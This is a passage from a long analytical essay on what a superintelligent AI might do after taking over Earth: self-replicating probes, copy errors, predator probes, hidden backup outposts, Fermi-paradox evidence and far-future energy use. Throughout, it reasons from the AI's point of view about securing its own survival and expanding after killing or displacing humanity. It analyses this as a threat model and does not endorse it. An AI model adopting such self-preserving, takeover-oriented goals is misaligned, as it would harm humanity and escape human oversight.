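The biologist Axel Kowald argued in 2015 that errors would make the probes break down. In an *error catastrophe*, each generation of a self-copying system makes slightly worse copies until nothing works. A simple model gives the threshold. Suppose a blueprint has L instructions, each has a small probability u of being wrong in the copy, and any mistake is fatal. A copy then has uL mistakes on average and a chance of about e^(−uL) of having none. If each working factory sends probes to n new stars, the number of working factories grows only if n·e^(−uL) is greater than 1, which means

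uL < ln n

If each factory makes two probes, uL has to stay below 0.69. Making 1,000 probes raises that limit only tenfold, to 6.9, so making more probes is a poor substitute for copying accurately.

Storing several copies of the blueprint works much better. Suppose the blueprint has a trillion bits, or 125 gigabytes, and radiation flips one bit in a million before the new factory reads it. A single copy would then contain a million errors. With three copies, the factory can compare them bit by bit and use whichever value appears at least twice. A bit comes out wrong only if two or more copies are wrong in the same place, which has a probability of about 3p², where p is the error rate of a single copy. With 2k + 1 copies, the probability is about

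C(2k+1, k+1) · p^(k+1)

where C(2k+1, k+1) is the number of ways to choose which k + 1 copies are wrong.

| Copies of the blueprint | Chance that a given bit is wrong | Wrong bits per blueprint | Wrong bits across 100 billion probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^−6 | 1 million | 10^17 |
| 3 | 3×10^−12 | 3 | 3×10^11 |
| 5 | 10^−17 | 0.00001 | 1 million |
| 7 | 3.5×10^−23 | 3.5×10^−11 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 1.3×10^−28 | 1.3×10^−16 | 0.00001 |

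Nine copies would take up just over a terabyte and would let the AI send a probe to every star in the galaxy with about a one in 80,000 chance of even one wrong bit anywhere.

The probes would have to compare and repair their copies regularly. If they waited until one bit in 10,000 had flipped, voting among nine copies would still leave about 130,000 wrong bits across the galaxy. The errors must also be independent, but a fault in the circuit that counts the votes could affect all nine copies at once. A factory could also compute a short digital fingerprint of its blueprint and request a new copy from a neighbour if the fingerprint was wrong.

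Kowald's argument also applies to the machinery. A worn tool may make a slightly inaccurate tool, which makes a worse one, and voting on the blueprint doesn't prevent this. But a factory can measure its parts against things that are the same everywhere, such as the wavelength of light from a particular atom. It can also make tools more accurate than those it started with, as engineers do when they make very flat plates by grinding three rough ones against one another in turn. An error catastrophe therefore looks avoidable, as long as each factory tests what it builds.

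### Probes that eat probes

Some errors might produce a probe that works well but does something other than what it was designed to do. Forgan examines a suggestion that mutated probes would start to prey on normal ones. Taking another probe apart for material may be the easiest way for a probe to copy itself.

He simulated 500 stars, each with its own populations of normal probes and predators, which could also travel between stars. At each star, the populations follow a version of the Lotka-Volterra equations, which biologists use for animals such as rabbits and foxes:

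dR/dt = bR(1 − R/K) − aRP

dP/dt = eRP − mP

R is the number of normal probes and P the number of predators, both in thousands. Normal probes multiply at rate b until they reach K, the most a star can support, and the parameter a sets how fast predators destroy them. Predators multiply by consuming normal probes, at a rate set by e, and die at rate m.

The number of predators stops changing when R = m/e. In Forgan's standard run, K is 20 and m/e is 1. If we ignore travel between stars, the predators reduce the normal probes from 20,000 per star to 1,000. That still leaves plenty at every star, and Forgan concludes that predators can't explain why we don't see any probes.

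Predators might also struggle to catch the normal probes at the edge of the expansion. Wiley points out that these probes already move outward as fast as they can and that predators also have to stop to copy themselves. Predators that stopped less often could overtake the edge in one direction, but not everywhere at once.

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, change one of Forgan's assumptions. Foxes starve without rabbits, but a mutated probe could probably still mine asteroids. In their model, the predators therefore keep multiplying even when there is nothing to hunt. The number of normal probes falls once the number of predators exceeds

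(α − B) / β

Here α is the rate at which normal probes multiply, B is the rate at which they mutate into predators, and β is the rate at which each predator destroys them. Since the predators never stop multiplying, they eventually become numerous enough to drive the normal probes to extinction. A single mutation is enough to start the process, and the mutants then spread about as fast as the original probes would have.

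Mutation therefore doesn't explain why astronomers have found no probes, because one kind of machine fills the galaxy either way. But it does give an AI a reason not to launch, since the AI could start an expansion and lose all of it to machines with different goals.

An obvious safeguard is a "kill" code that shuts a probe down if it differs too much from the original. Chen and colleagues advise against this because the code links a probe's ability to recognise its own kind with its ability to gather material. One mutation could then damage both and create predators that eat only normal probes. But their advice is for someone who wants the number of probes to keep growing. An AI that cared more about what the probes did than about how many there were might accept this risk.

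It could also make such mutations very rare by storing nine copies of the blueprint. Most random errors would break a probe, and few would turn a mining machine into a competent hunter. As Nicholson and Forgan note, evolution has no foresight, whereas a self-copying machine has a designer. The designer can look for dangerous errors in advance.

### Drift through learning

Voting protects only what the AI has written down, and its copies can still diverge as they learn. Suppose two copies have the goal of creating as many happy minds as possible. After 100,000 years of separate research, one decides that a simple circuit is happy and covers its planets with such circuits. The other thinks this is a terrible waste. They now disagree about what to do with a whole star system, though their original instructions are intact. According to the forum question, even copies with identical goals could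 clash, because each judges the situation from its own observations.

The AI could limit this drift by having each factory pass on the original blueprint without its own later beliefs. Each new copy would start with the same views, so changes could build up over one factory's lifetime but not over thousands of generations. The factory could send useful discoveries separately, for the new copy to check. But a factory whose views had changed might pass them on anyway.

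The AI could also send machines that don't learn. They might be able to mine asteroids and build more mines, but not negotiate with aliens or repair something nobody expected to fail. How much learning matters depends on the goal. Two copies of a paperclip maximiser could probably learn for a very long time and still agree on what a paperclip is.

An AI that stayed at home would still learn and change, but its parts could compare their conclusions much more often than if it had expanded, because a signal crosses the Earth's orbit in about 17 minutes.

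### Turning inward

A compact AI can also think faster as a single mind. If it were spread over ten light years, any thought that needed information from both ends would take at least ten years. John Smart's *transcension hypothesis* predicts that advanced civilisations will turn inward, towards ever denser and more efficient computing. In his 2012 paper, Smart suggests that they eventually leave our universe through something like a black hole.

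Milan Ćirković and Robert Bradbury proposed a less exotic version in 2006. They expect civilisations devoted to computing to move towards the outer galaxy, where it is colder. The least energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, so a colder computer can do more with the same energy. According to Williams's *Why don't we see robotic civilizations rapidly expanding across the universe?* (2023), Ćirković later contrasted an expanding "Empire-State" with a "City-State" that tries to use what it has more efficiently.

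These ideas explain why an AI might keep its main computers close together, and perhaps move them, but not why it would leave everything else alone. It could still send simple machines to other stars to bring back fuel. Ivliev adds that an AI could use nearly all its resources for computing at home and a tiny fraction for backups elsewhere, since a disaster could destroy a compact civilisation all at once.

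### No wish to leave

The astrophysicist Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that AI would remove the motive for expansion. He expects civilisations to hand over more of their complicated decisions to AI. According to Universe Today's *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, he thinks a truly rational AI would reject romance, conquest and prestige as reasons to travel through space, and would cancel plans for a galactic empire if those were the main reasons for building it.

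This could be true of an AI that advises people who want an empire for glory. But the argument that resources help with almost any goal doesn't depend on a desire for glory. Omohundro's chess robot seeks energy so that it can win more games. Ivliev makes the same objection when he writes that "rationality is goal-relative", meaning that an AI can reject a project as pointless only by the standard of its own goals.

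The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio argue in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* that machines may not want to expand. Natural selection favoured creatures that were good at surviving and competing, but it won't shape the machines that come after us, which might live for a billion years and lead "quiet, contemplative lives". Rees and Livio claim only that this is possible, and they think we won't be able to understand the machines' motives. An AI that has conquered the Earth has already acted aggressively without having evolved to, but it may have done so only because people were in its way, and it could still turn to contemplation afterwards.

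The mathematician Daniel Vallstrom reaches a similar conclusion from nearly the opposite premise. According to Williams, Vallstrom thinks evolution will continue among AIs and push them to cooperate, as it did with living things. He also expects extra resources to become less and less useful, until trade and sharing make more sense than growth and nobody has a reason to fill a galaxy. Evolution doesn't always favour rapid reproduction, since a population that outgrows its resources suffers. Vallstrom adds that human births peaked in 2012.

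After a takeover, the AI may have nobody to cooperate with except its own copies. Extra resources also lose their value for only some goals, and not for a paperclip maximiser's. If the copies differed, evolution could just as easily work against restraint, because those that kept expanding would come to hold most of the space. Vallstrom himself speculates that AIs might prepare for the far future by gathering clusters of galaxies together and making stars last longer, which would require expanding a very long way first.

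### Backups instead of an empire

Ivliev accepts that a rational AI might have no use for an empire, but he thinks it would still want *quiet expansion*. He lists six reasons for a civilisation to send machines to other stars: to survive a disaster at home, preserve knowledge, observe other planets, preserve living things, keep spare computers, and have more options later. An AI that had killed everyone probably wouldn't care much about preserving life, and it might not be curious about other planets. But survival, spare computers and more options would help with almost any lasting goal.

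His typical probe weighs 10 kilograms and travels at 1% of light speed. Its kinetic energy is 4.5×10^13 joules, about as much as the sunlight falling on one square kilometre near the Earth in nine hours. Slow probes are also easier to stop. With the exhaust speed Armstrong and Sandberg give for a fusion rocket, braking from 1% of light speed would require fuel weighing only about 13% as much as the probe and its engine, although the engine might weigh much more than 10 kilograms.

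An AI that launched one probe a year could, in about 20,000 years, reach all of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light years. Ivliev estimates that if each successful probe then built two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years. Each would use little power, stay dormant for long periods, send few messages and copy itself only within limits. Astronomers searching for the waste heat of whole galaxies would not notice them.

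He also argues that universal restraint is unlikely, because even if most civilisations stayed at home, a few would value backups enough to send some. This is relevant to why we see no signs of other civilisations, but it is little help in predicting what one particular AI would do.

### What a rival would cost

Ivliev sums up the case for backups in a short condition:

pV > c

Here p is the chance, per billion years, of a disaster that would destroy the civilisation or send it back to the beginning if it had no backup. V is the value it places on its long-term survival and on preserving its knowledge and living heritage. For an AI, we can take V to be the value of continuing to pursue its goal. The last term, c, is the fraction of its total energy budget that the backups use.

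We can compare the two sides only if we measure them in the same unit. Let V = 1 stand for everything the AI could achieve with its whole energy budget over a billion years. If p is 1%, backups are worthwhile as long as they use less than 1% of that energy.

They would use far less. Launching 10,000 of Ivliev's probes takes less energy than the Earth receives from the sun in three seconds. Even if the AI had only the Earth's sunlight for energy, c would be about 8×10^−17. If factories, failures and energy losses raised the programme's energy use a millionfold, c would still be less than one part in ten billion.

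But c counts only energy, and a distant copy could become a rival. Suppose q is the chance that the backups work when the AI needs them, and r is the chance, per billion years, that they produce a rival that destroys everything the AI values. The condition becomes

pqV > c + rV

Since c is so small, this is almost the same as pq > r. V no longer matters, because the rival threatens the same thing the backups protect. Ivliev says a cautious agent will favour sending backups as long as there is some risk of disaster and it places some value on the future. With rivals included, the agent also has to believe its copies are safer than its home.

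If p is 1% and q is 90%, r has to be below 0.9%. With 10,000 outposts, each one's chance of producing a fatal rival then has to be below about one in a million.

The AI could avoid most of this risk by sending fewer outposts, because the first few provide nearly all the protection. Suppose p is 1% and each outpost independently has a 90% chance of working. One outpost reduces the chance of losing everything in a disaster from 1% to 0.1%, and a second reduces it to 0.01%. The AI should stop when the next outpost would add more risk than it removes.

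| Chance that each outpost produces a fatal rival | Outposts worth sending |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | None |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| 1 in a million | 4 |
| 1 in a trillion | 10 |

An AI that wanted only to survive local disasters would therefore send at most a few outposts, far fewer than Ivliev expects. It might want many more if it feared an alien civilisation with the resources of a whole galaxy.

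A paperclip maximiser would hardly be cautious. If expansion could multiply its output by 100 billion, it would expand even with a 99% chance of losing everything to rivals, because it would still make a billion times as many paperclips on average. The risk from rivals mainly deters AIs that can get most of what they want at home.

Making a backup both useful and safe is also hard. An archive with no factory can't become a rival, but it is useless if nobody is left to read it. A backup that can restart the AI's work must be able to make its own decisions, build an industry and copy itself, which are the same abilities a rival needs. Ivliev wants the civilisation at home to be able to shut down any outpost, but a backup has to work when home no longer exists. Barlow's probes stop building if they hear nothing from Earth for 1,000 years, whereas a backup should start work when it stops hearing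 from home.

A broken antenna or an enemy's jamming could then trigger the outpost too early, while the original AI was still running. To prevent this, the outpost could first send a small probe home to check. From ten light years away, at 1% of light speed, the trip would take 1,000 years and the probe's report another ten. An AI planning for billions of years could easily wait that long.

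## What does the empty sky tell us?

An AI that took over the Earth might not be the first of its kind. If civilisations elsewhere had built superintelligences long ago and lost control of them, and the machines had then expanded, we should be able to see the results, or the machines should have used the Earth for material before humans evolved. Astronomers have found no sign of such machines, so either at least one of these events is rare or the machines are hard to see.

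### Could AI be the Great Filter?

The economist Robin Hanson coined the term *Great Filter* for whatever makes it so rare for dead matter to lead to a visibly expanding civilisation. The filter could lie in our past, for instance if life almost never begins, or in our future, if civilisations like ours nearly always destroy themselves. Some people suggest they do so by building AI.

An AI takeover can't by itself explain why the sky looks empty. An AI that replaced its makers could launch probes and surround stars with energy collectors at least as well as they could have, so distant astronomers would see much the same thing whether or not a takeover had happened.

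Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that AI ends almost all civilisations before they can settle a second planet. AI improves quickly because it is mainly a computing problem, while a self-sufficient colony may take many decades or centuries to build. He therefore expects a typical civilisation to send out radio signals for only 100 to 200 years. On his optimistic assumptions, one such civilisation appears in our galaxy every 100 years. The Drake equation multiplies that rate by how long they last, which gives only one or two at any moment. Today's radio telescopes cover so little of the sky at once that they would probably miss them.

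This could explain why nobody has picked up a radio signal, but an AI might last far longer than its makers. If each of these civilisations left behind an AI that survived for 100 million years, the same equation would give a million AIs in the galaxy today. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) objects that even if the 200-year limit applies to living civilisations, the machines that replace them should also be visible.

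Garrett describes two ways for AI to end a civilisation. In one, AI weapons escalate a conflict into a nuclear war, which destroys the machines along with everyone else. In the other, a superintelligence kills its makers, perhaps with an engineered virus, and survives. Only the first removes everything that could expand into space. Garrett says that machines would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy, so his filter explains the empty sky only if it nearly always destroys the machines too.

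AIs that kill their makers could explain the empty sky only if almost none of them spread through the galaxy. If one civilisation had appeared in our galaxy every 100 years, there would have been 50 million over the last five billion years. If just one in ten million of those had left behind an AI that filled the galaxy, there would have been about five such AIs, and filling it takes only millions of years. It is hard to see why almost every AI that killed everyone would then break down or stay at home, though any one of them might well.

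Perhaps few civilisations ever build an AI. Garrett notes that biologists' estimates of how often life and intelligence arise are many orders of magnitude lower than the ones he uses. If the biologists are right, there may have been no earlier AIs in our galaxy, and we don't need AI to explain the silence.

### How much does silence rule out?

Suppose that N takeovers have already happened in places where we could see the results, and that each had an independent chance q of leading to visible expansion. The probability that we see nothing is

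(1 − q)^N

With 1,000 earlier takeovers, silence is less than 5% likely once q exceeds about 0.003.

| Earlier takeovers (N) | Value of q that makes silence 5% likely |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, because silence is certain |
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 |
| 1 million | 0.000003 |

For large N, the limit on q is about 3/N, so silence limits the expected number of visible expansions, N times q, to about three. We can't tell from silence whether takeovers are common but rarely lead to expansion, or rare but almost always lead to it.

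N could easily be zero. De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, ran the Drake equation 100,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In his main scenario, the galaxy had no detectable intelligence, living or artificial, in 36% of runs. When he made the origin of life much less likely, that share rose to about 95%. He also cites a 2018 study by Sandberg and colleagues, which put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at 30% or more. Even if other civilisations exist, they may never have built a superintelligence, or may have kept control of the ones they built.

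The formula also assumes that each AI's fate is independent of the others. Suppose there is a 10% chance that superintelligences everywhere discover the same good reason to stay at home. The probability of silence is then at least 10%, even after a million takeovers. Kipping cites a common objection, that explanations like this commit the "monocultural fallacy" of expecting every civilisation to make the same choice. The objection is weaker for superintelligences if they tend to reason alike. People who accept instrumental convergence already expect very different agents to act alike in some ways, so they can't dismiss a reason for staying at home just because every AI would have to share it.

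### Why we might not see them coming

N isn't limited to our own galaxy, because machines could have reached us from others. Kipping calculates how few launches it would take to fill the universe by now. In his model, every galaxy has the same small chance per year of producing self-spreading machines, which move outward at a constant speed and leave no room for observers like us. He assumes launches become possible either 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, a cautious estimate of when the first technological civilisations could have appeared, or at 4.5 billion years, which he finds more realistic.

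| Speed | Earliest start after the Big Bang | Launches needed to fill half the universe by today |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 7.3 billion years | 1 per 240,000 galaxies |
| 10% | 4.5 billion years | 1 per million galaxies |
| Almost light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 per billion galaxies |

The fraction of galaxies that remain empty is e^(−kλ), where λ is the launch rate and k depends on the speed and the starting time. A roughly tenfold increase in the launch rate therefore takes the universe from half full to 99.9% full. If the universe is still mostly empty, launches must be extremely rare.

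Machines could already have spread through half the universe and the sky could still look empty to us. If they start d light years away and spread at a fraction v of light speed, they are visible for about d(1/v − 1) years before they arrive, ignoring the expansion of space. Machines that start a billion light years away would be visible for a billion years at half of light speed, but for only about 10 million years at 99% of it. Any observers the machines had already reached would be gone, so everyone still able to look at the sky would be somewhere the machines had not yet arrived.

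In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, the physicist S. Jay Olson (2017) adopts a premise from the literature on AI risk that a superintelligence will seek resources unless its designers carefully prevent it. He concludes that even if alien species "tend to be monks", their accidents with AI could be among the largest visible things in the universe.

Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, gives the chance of seeing at least one of these expansions. Consider all the places and times from which light has had time to reach us. Machines moving at a fraction v of light speed would also have had time to reach us from v³ of that volume. We know that nobody launched from there, so any expansion we can see must have started in the remaining 1 − v³. That leaves 88% of the volume at half of light speed, but only 3%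 at 99%. If machines have already taken a fraction h of the universe, the chance that we can see at least one expansion is

p = 1 − (1 − h)^(1/v³ − 1)

| Speed of expansion | Chance of seeing one if machines hold 10% of the universe | Chance if they hold 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 52% | 99% |
| 80% | 10% | 48% |
| 90% | 4% | 23% |
| 99% | 0.3% | 2% |

An empty sky is therefore good evidence against widespread expansion at half the speed of light, but almost no evidence against expansion at 99% of it. A superintelligence would probably prefer to travel fast, so superintelligent AIs may be the hardest to see. Olson also assumes that the machines visibly change every place they reach. If they don't, an empty sky is even weaker evidence against expansion.

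### Grabby aliens

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) begins with a different puzzle: why humans appeared so early. The universe is less than 14 billion years old, but many small stars will last for trillions of years. If planets around these stars can support life, most civilisations should appear long after ours.

The puzzle gets worse if evolution has to pass through several *hard steps*, each of which would usually take longer than a planet's lifetime. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time T is proportional to T^n. With six steps, a planet that lasts twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce a civilisation, which strongly favours planets around long-lived stars.

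Hanson and colleagues explain this with a deadline. *Grabby* civilisations expand quickly, visibly change the regions they take, and stop others like us from arising there. If they will soon fill the universe, civilisations like ours can only arise early, while there is still empty space. The model has three parameters and would apply equally well to AIs that had replaced their makers.

| Parameter | Evidence | Estimate |
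|---|---|---|
| How steeply the chance of a grabby civilisation rises with time (the power n) | The timing of events in the Earth's history | About 6, plausibly 3 to 12 |
| How often grabby civilisations appear | The date at which humans appeared | Roughly 1 per million galaxies |
| How fast they expand | The lack of any visible in our sky | More than half of light speed |

The first estimate uses the fact that when a planet completes all its hard steps, they tend to be evenly spaced in time. The Earth will be habitable for about 5.4 billion years. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests 12.5 steps, since that many steps would divide 5.4 billion years into 13.5 intervals of 0.4 billion years each. About 1.1 billion habitable years remain, which suggests 3.9 steps. Hanson and colleagues choose 6 as a cautious middle value.

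"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates from its model that grabby civilisations, which expand and prevent others from arising in their territory, already control 40–50% of the universe. It also estimates that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

These figures depend on several assumptions. Hanson and colleagues treat the present date as typical of the dates when grabby civilisations begin, which presupposes that others exist. Kipping points out that a 2025 paper by Mills and colleagues challenged the hard-steps model. Planets around small stars may also be uninhabitable, in which case humans aren't especially early. Hanson and colleagues reply that this would require life to develop much as it did on Earth, when it might also develop in other ways,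 for example on worlds covered by ocean. Because they use the empty sky to estimate the speed of expansion, they can't also count the empty sky as a successful prediction.

In the model, expansion could be common among AIs and our galaxy could still be silent. Hanson and colleagues calculate that quiet civilisations would have to outnumber grabby ones by more than 10,000 to one for us to expect even one other civilisation in our galaxy's whole history. If every civilisation suffered a takeover and one takeover in ten led to grabby expansion, we should expect fewer than 0.001 other civilisations in that history. The nearest earlier takeovers would be in other galaxies, and we wouldn't yet see them if the machines expanded fast enough.

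### Does our own existence count as evidence?

If machines had taken our galaxy apart before humans evolved, we wouldn't exist to observe it. Whether we can learn anything from finding it intact depends on how we should reason about our own place in the universe, which philosophers disagree about.

According to the *self-sampling assumption*, we should reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. In a universe where machines have taken 99.9% of galaxies, everyone like us lives in the other 0.1% and finds their own galaxy intact. As Kipping explains, finding ours intact is therefore little evidence against such a universe, as long as it contains some observers like us.

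The *self-indication assumption* gives more weight to universes with more observers in our position. Kipping assumes that civilisations like ours arise in proportion to the launch rate λ, so their number today is proportional to λe^(−kλ). Hardly any appear if λ is very low, and machines leave them almost nowhere to live if it is very high. Their number is highest when machines have taken about 63% of the universe.

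Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, apply the same assumption to the fraction of civilisations at our stage that go on to expand. They also call this fraction q, but it covers all such civilisations, whether or not an AI takes over. Starting from extreme uncertainty about how often civilisations appear, they find that we should divide the probability we give to each value of q by q. If we had thought 10% and 0.1% equally likely, this correction would give the lower value a probability of 99%. A low q allows a universe to produce many civilisations like ours without filling up with machines. The correction for expansion speed is even stronger, because it divides by the cube of the speed. It multiplies the odds of a top speed of 10% of light speed, relative to 90%, by 729.

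On this assumption, an empty galaxy is evidence about q by itself. But Olson and Ord's q can be low for many reasons, such as civilisations dying out before they can build probes. They add that if humanity developed the technology to expand, this would push the estimate of q back towards its original value. An AI that had taken over the Earth and built an industry in space would already have overcome many of the obstacles that might make q low, so an empty galaxy is much weaker evidence about whether that AI would launch probes.

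### Where astronomers have looked

Radio searches provide only weak evidence about whether an AI has expanded through space, since it could fill a galaxy without sending us a message. Garrett cites a search by the Breakthrough Listen project that covered 1,327 nearby stars, a tiny fraction of those in the galaxy.

Heat is a better sign because it is hard to avoid. A Dyson swarm would have to give off nearly all the energy it collects, mostly as infrared light. The G-HAT project used NASA's WISE satellite to look for this heat in about 100,000 galaxies. In 2015 it reported that none of them was turning more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared heat. Fifty were bright enough in the infrared for the figure to exceed 50%, though dust warmed by young stars can produce the same effect. The search would have missed an AI that used 10% of its galaxy's starlight.

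G-HAT is also more likely to find an AI that fills one galaxy and stays there than one that keeps expanding. If an AI in a galaxy 300 million light years away sent out probes at 80% of light speed, we would have only 75 million years to see it before they reached us. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (Olson, 2015) finds that the nearest visible expanding civilization is probably much further away than this in nearly all plausible scenarios. Olson also expects astronomers to find whole groups of altered galaxies more easily than single ones.

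Project Hephaistos searched about five million stars in our own galaxy for partly finished Dyson swarms. In 2024 it reported seven candidates, all small red stars with more infrared light than expected. Other astronomers soon found radio sources close to three of them, which suggests the extra light comes from dusty galaxies in the background.

*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) discusses the argument that unrestrained self-replicating probes would consume the galaxy within 150 generations and number about 10^47. The planets and asteroids are still here, so no such probes have reached the Solar System.

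Small machines would be harder to detect. An outpost ten metres wide in the asteroid belt would reflect about one ten-thousandth as much light as a one-kilometre asteroid with a similar surface, and astronomers' catalogues are incomplete even for asteroids several hundred metres across. Orbiters have photographed most of the Moon in enough detail to show objects a few metres wide, but the photographs would not show anything buried. The Solar System could therefore contain many undetected outposts of the kind Ivliev expects from quiet expansion.

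### Which hypotheses does silence test?

| What earlier AIs usually did | Would we have noticed? |
|---|---|
| Took apart every planet in our galaxy | We wouldn't exist |
| Used most of the starlight in one nearby galaxy and stayed there | Probably |
| Spread between galaxies at half of light speed or less | Probably, if they had taken much of the universe |
| Spread between galaxies at close to light speed | Only shortly before they arrived |
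| Sent out a few small, quiet outposts | No |
| Stopped after taking over their planet | No |

Even where silence is good evidence, it is often stronger evidence about how many takeovers there have been than about what AIs do afterwards. Suppose there have been either no earlier takeovers or 1,000, and the chance that a takeover leads to visible expansion is either 50% or 0.1%. If we think the two options are equally likely in each case, each of the four combinations starts with a probability of 25%.

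| Earlier takeovers | Chance that each leads to expansion | Chance of silence | Probability after we see nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 42% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 100% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 50% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 37% | 16% |

The probability that there were no earlier takeovers rises from 50% to 84%. The probability that a takeover has an even chance of leading to expansion, which is the figure we need for an AI from Earth, falls only from 50% to 42%. It would fall from 50% to 33% if astronomers instead found a single planet where an AI had taken over and then clearly gone no further.

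## What happens once everything reachable is settled?

An expanding AI would eventually run out of new galaxies to reach. The last probes would arrive tens of billions of years from now, long after the sun has burned out. Its next actions would depend on why it had expanded.

Three example AIs cover much of the range of possible goals. The first is the paperclip maximiser. The second, the *calculator*, wants to do as much computing as it can. The third, the *gardener*, wants to keep one planet in perfect order for as long as possible, and has settled other galaxies only for supplies and protection.

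### Galaxies that can't send anything back

An AI could settle many galaxies that it would never hear from again. Ord's limit of 16.5 billion light years, measured by where galaxies are today, applies to a one-way trip at the speed of light. A round trip has to fit within the same total, so it can go only half as far, to 8.25 billion light years. This *return horizon* encloses one eighth of the volume that light could reach. If the outward probe holds a steady 90% of light speed and the reply travels as light, the furthest distance d satisfies

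d/0.9 + d = 16.5

which gives about 7.8 billion light years. The same probe could settle galaxies nearly twice as far away, at almost 15 billion.

A reply from near the horizon would also be very weak, because the expansion of space stretches light, which reduces its energy. The table shows the best case, in which the probe travels at almost the speed of light and starts beaming energy home the moment it arrives.

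| Distance today (light years) | Share of the reachable volume within that distance | Share of the beamed energy that gets home |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.02% | 93% |
| 3 billion | 0.6% | 77% |
| 5 billion | 2.8% | 56% |
| 7 billion | 7.6% | 26% |
| 8 billion | 11% | 6% |

Across the whole reachable universe, beams could bring home at most about 5% of the energy that the AI's machines could produce. The actual share would be smaller, because the probes would be slower than this limit assumes and would need time to build an industry. A probe that travelled 5 billion light years at 90% of light speed and then spent two billion years building would get slightly less than half of its energy home. If the AI treated that distance as its practical limit, it would recover between 1% and 2% of the total.

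Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate how much matter the AI could send home instead. The rockets would have to burn much of their cargo as fuel. Even if the colonists had travelled out at the speed of light, only 7.7% of the reachable mass would make it back. That is still about 2,700 times the mass of a typical supercluster, a large group of galaxy clusters. The amount falls roughly a hundredfold if the rockets can't run on thin gas or dark matter.

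Beaming is difficult too, because the sender has to aim at a place agreed billions of years earlier, where the receiver may not exist yet, and can't find out whether it has missed. The receiver would also have to be huge. Machines that consumed a galaxy within a billion years or two might send 10^40 watts. To receive that at a megawatt per square metre, several hundred times the strength of sunlight on Earth, the receiver would have to be about 12 light years across.

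The AI would also have to spread the energy out, because energy has gravity just as matter does. The stars within about four billion light years have a combined mass of 2.6 billion billion suns, by Sandberg and colleagues' figures. If the AI brought back a fifth of that mass as energy and stored it all within 160,000 light years of one point, the energy would collapse into a black hole bigger than the Milky Way.

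The paperclip maximiser has no reason to go to this trouble. Paperclips in an unreachable galaxy still count towards its goal, and making them there doesn't require energy from elsewhere, since fusing hydrogen into iron releases energy. So it would make paperclips in each galaxy separately.

The calculator's choice depends on what kind of computing it values. If it values separate calculations equally wherever they happen, it too can leave its colonies alone. If it wants one connected mind, the galaxies beyond the return horizon are useless to it, and the nearer ones are useful mainly as fuel.

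The gardener has the best reason to bring energy home. Within about 120 billion years, typical clusters of galaxies will be completely cut off from one another. The gardener might also welcome this, because no rival from another cluster could then reach the garden.

### Saving matter for later

An AI with plans for the distant future might want to put out stars because they are wasteful. SC2_Alexandros (2025), a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, argues that an AI planning over trillions of years would remove hydrogen from the sun early. A star's brightness is roughly proportional to its mass to the power of 3.5. If the AI removed half of a star's mass, the star would shine about one eleventh as brightly and last nearly six times as long, and the AI could keep the removed hydrogen.

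How much this saves depends on how the AI gets its energy. According to Sandberg and colleagues, a typical star turns only about 0.07% of its mass into light over its life. Matter that spirals into a black hole gets extremely hot and gives off about 6% of its mass as energy if the hole isn't spinning, and up to 42% if it's spinning as fast as possible. An AI that could feed stars to the fastest-spinning black holes would therefore lose less than 0.2% of its potential energy by letting the stars burn out first.

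This weakens one reason for hurrying that Yudkowsky and Soares give in their story of Sable. If three of the 20 billion reachable galaxies become unreachable each year, the AI loses about a thousand times as much to the expansion of space as to burning stars. It would have a strong reason to launch its probes early, but it could leave most stars alone for billions of years after the probes arrived.

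Cold matter already stores energy well, because a planet or a cloud of hydrogen can be left alone until it can be fed to a black hole. Only energy that arrives as light has to be stored in another form. The AI could use it to spin up a black hole and later recover up to 29% of the hole's total energy by slowing it down. It could also make antimatter, which releases all its energy when it meets ordinary matter, though some of that energy escapes as particles that are almost impossible to catch. The antimatter would have to be kept light years away from everything else, and the machines that handled it would have to be made of antimatter too.

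Very small black holes slowly evaporate into radiation, which the AI could also collect, but it couldn't turn them off. A black hole that lasts a billion years weighs about 70 million tonnes, is smaller than a proton, and gives off energy faster and faster until it explodes. Such a black hole would suit an AI that used energy on a fixed schedule better than one that wanted to save it for later.

For a calculator that gathers energy at home, the whole plan might look like this.

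| Time from now | What the calculator does |
|---|---|
| The first few hundred thousand years | Launches its probes |
| Up to 2 billion years | Fills the Milky Way and its neighbours, and builds receivers |
| 2 to 20 billion years | Collects energy from other galaxies and stores it |
| 20 billion to 1 trillion years | Does very little while the universe cools |
| 1 trillion to 10^32 years | Computes, very slowly |
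| 10^32 to 10^35 years | Stops when its energy runs out or its matter decays |

The dates are rough, and the long wait in the fourth row is controversial.

### Why a computer might wait for the cold

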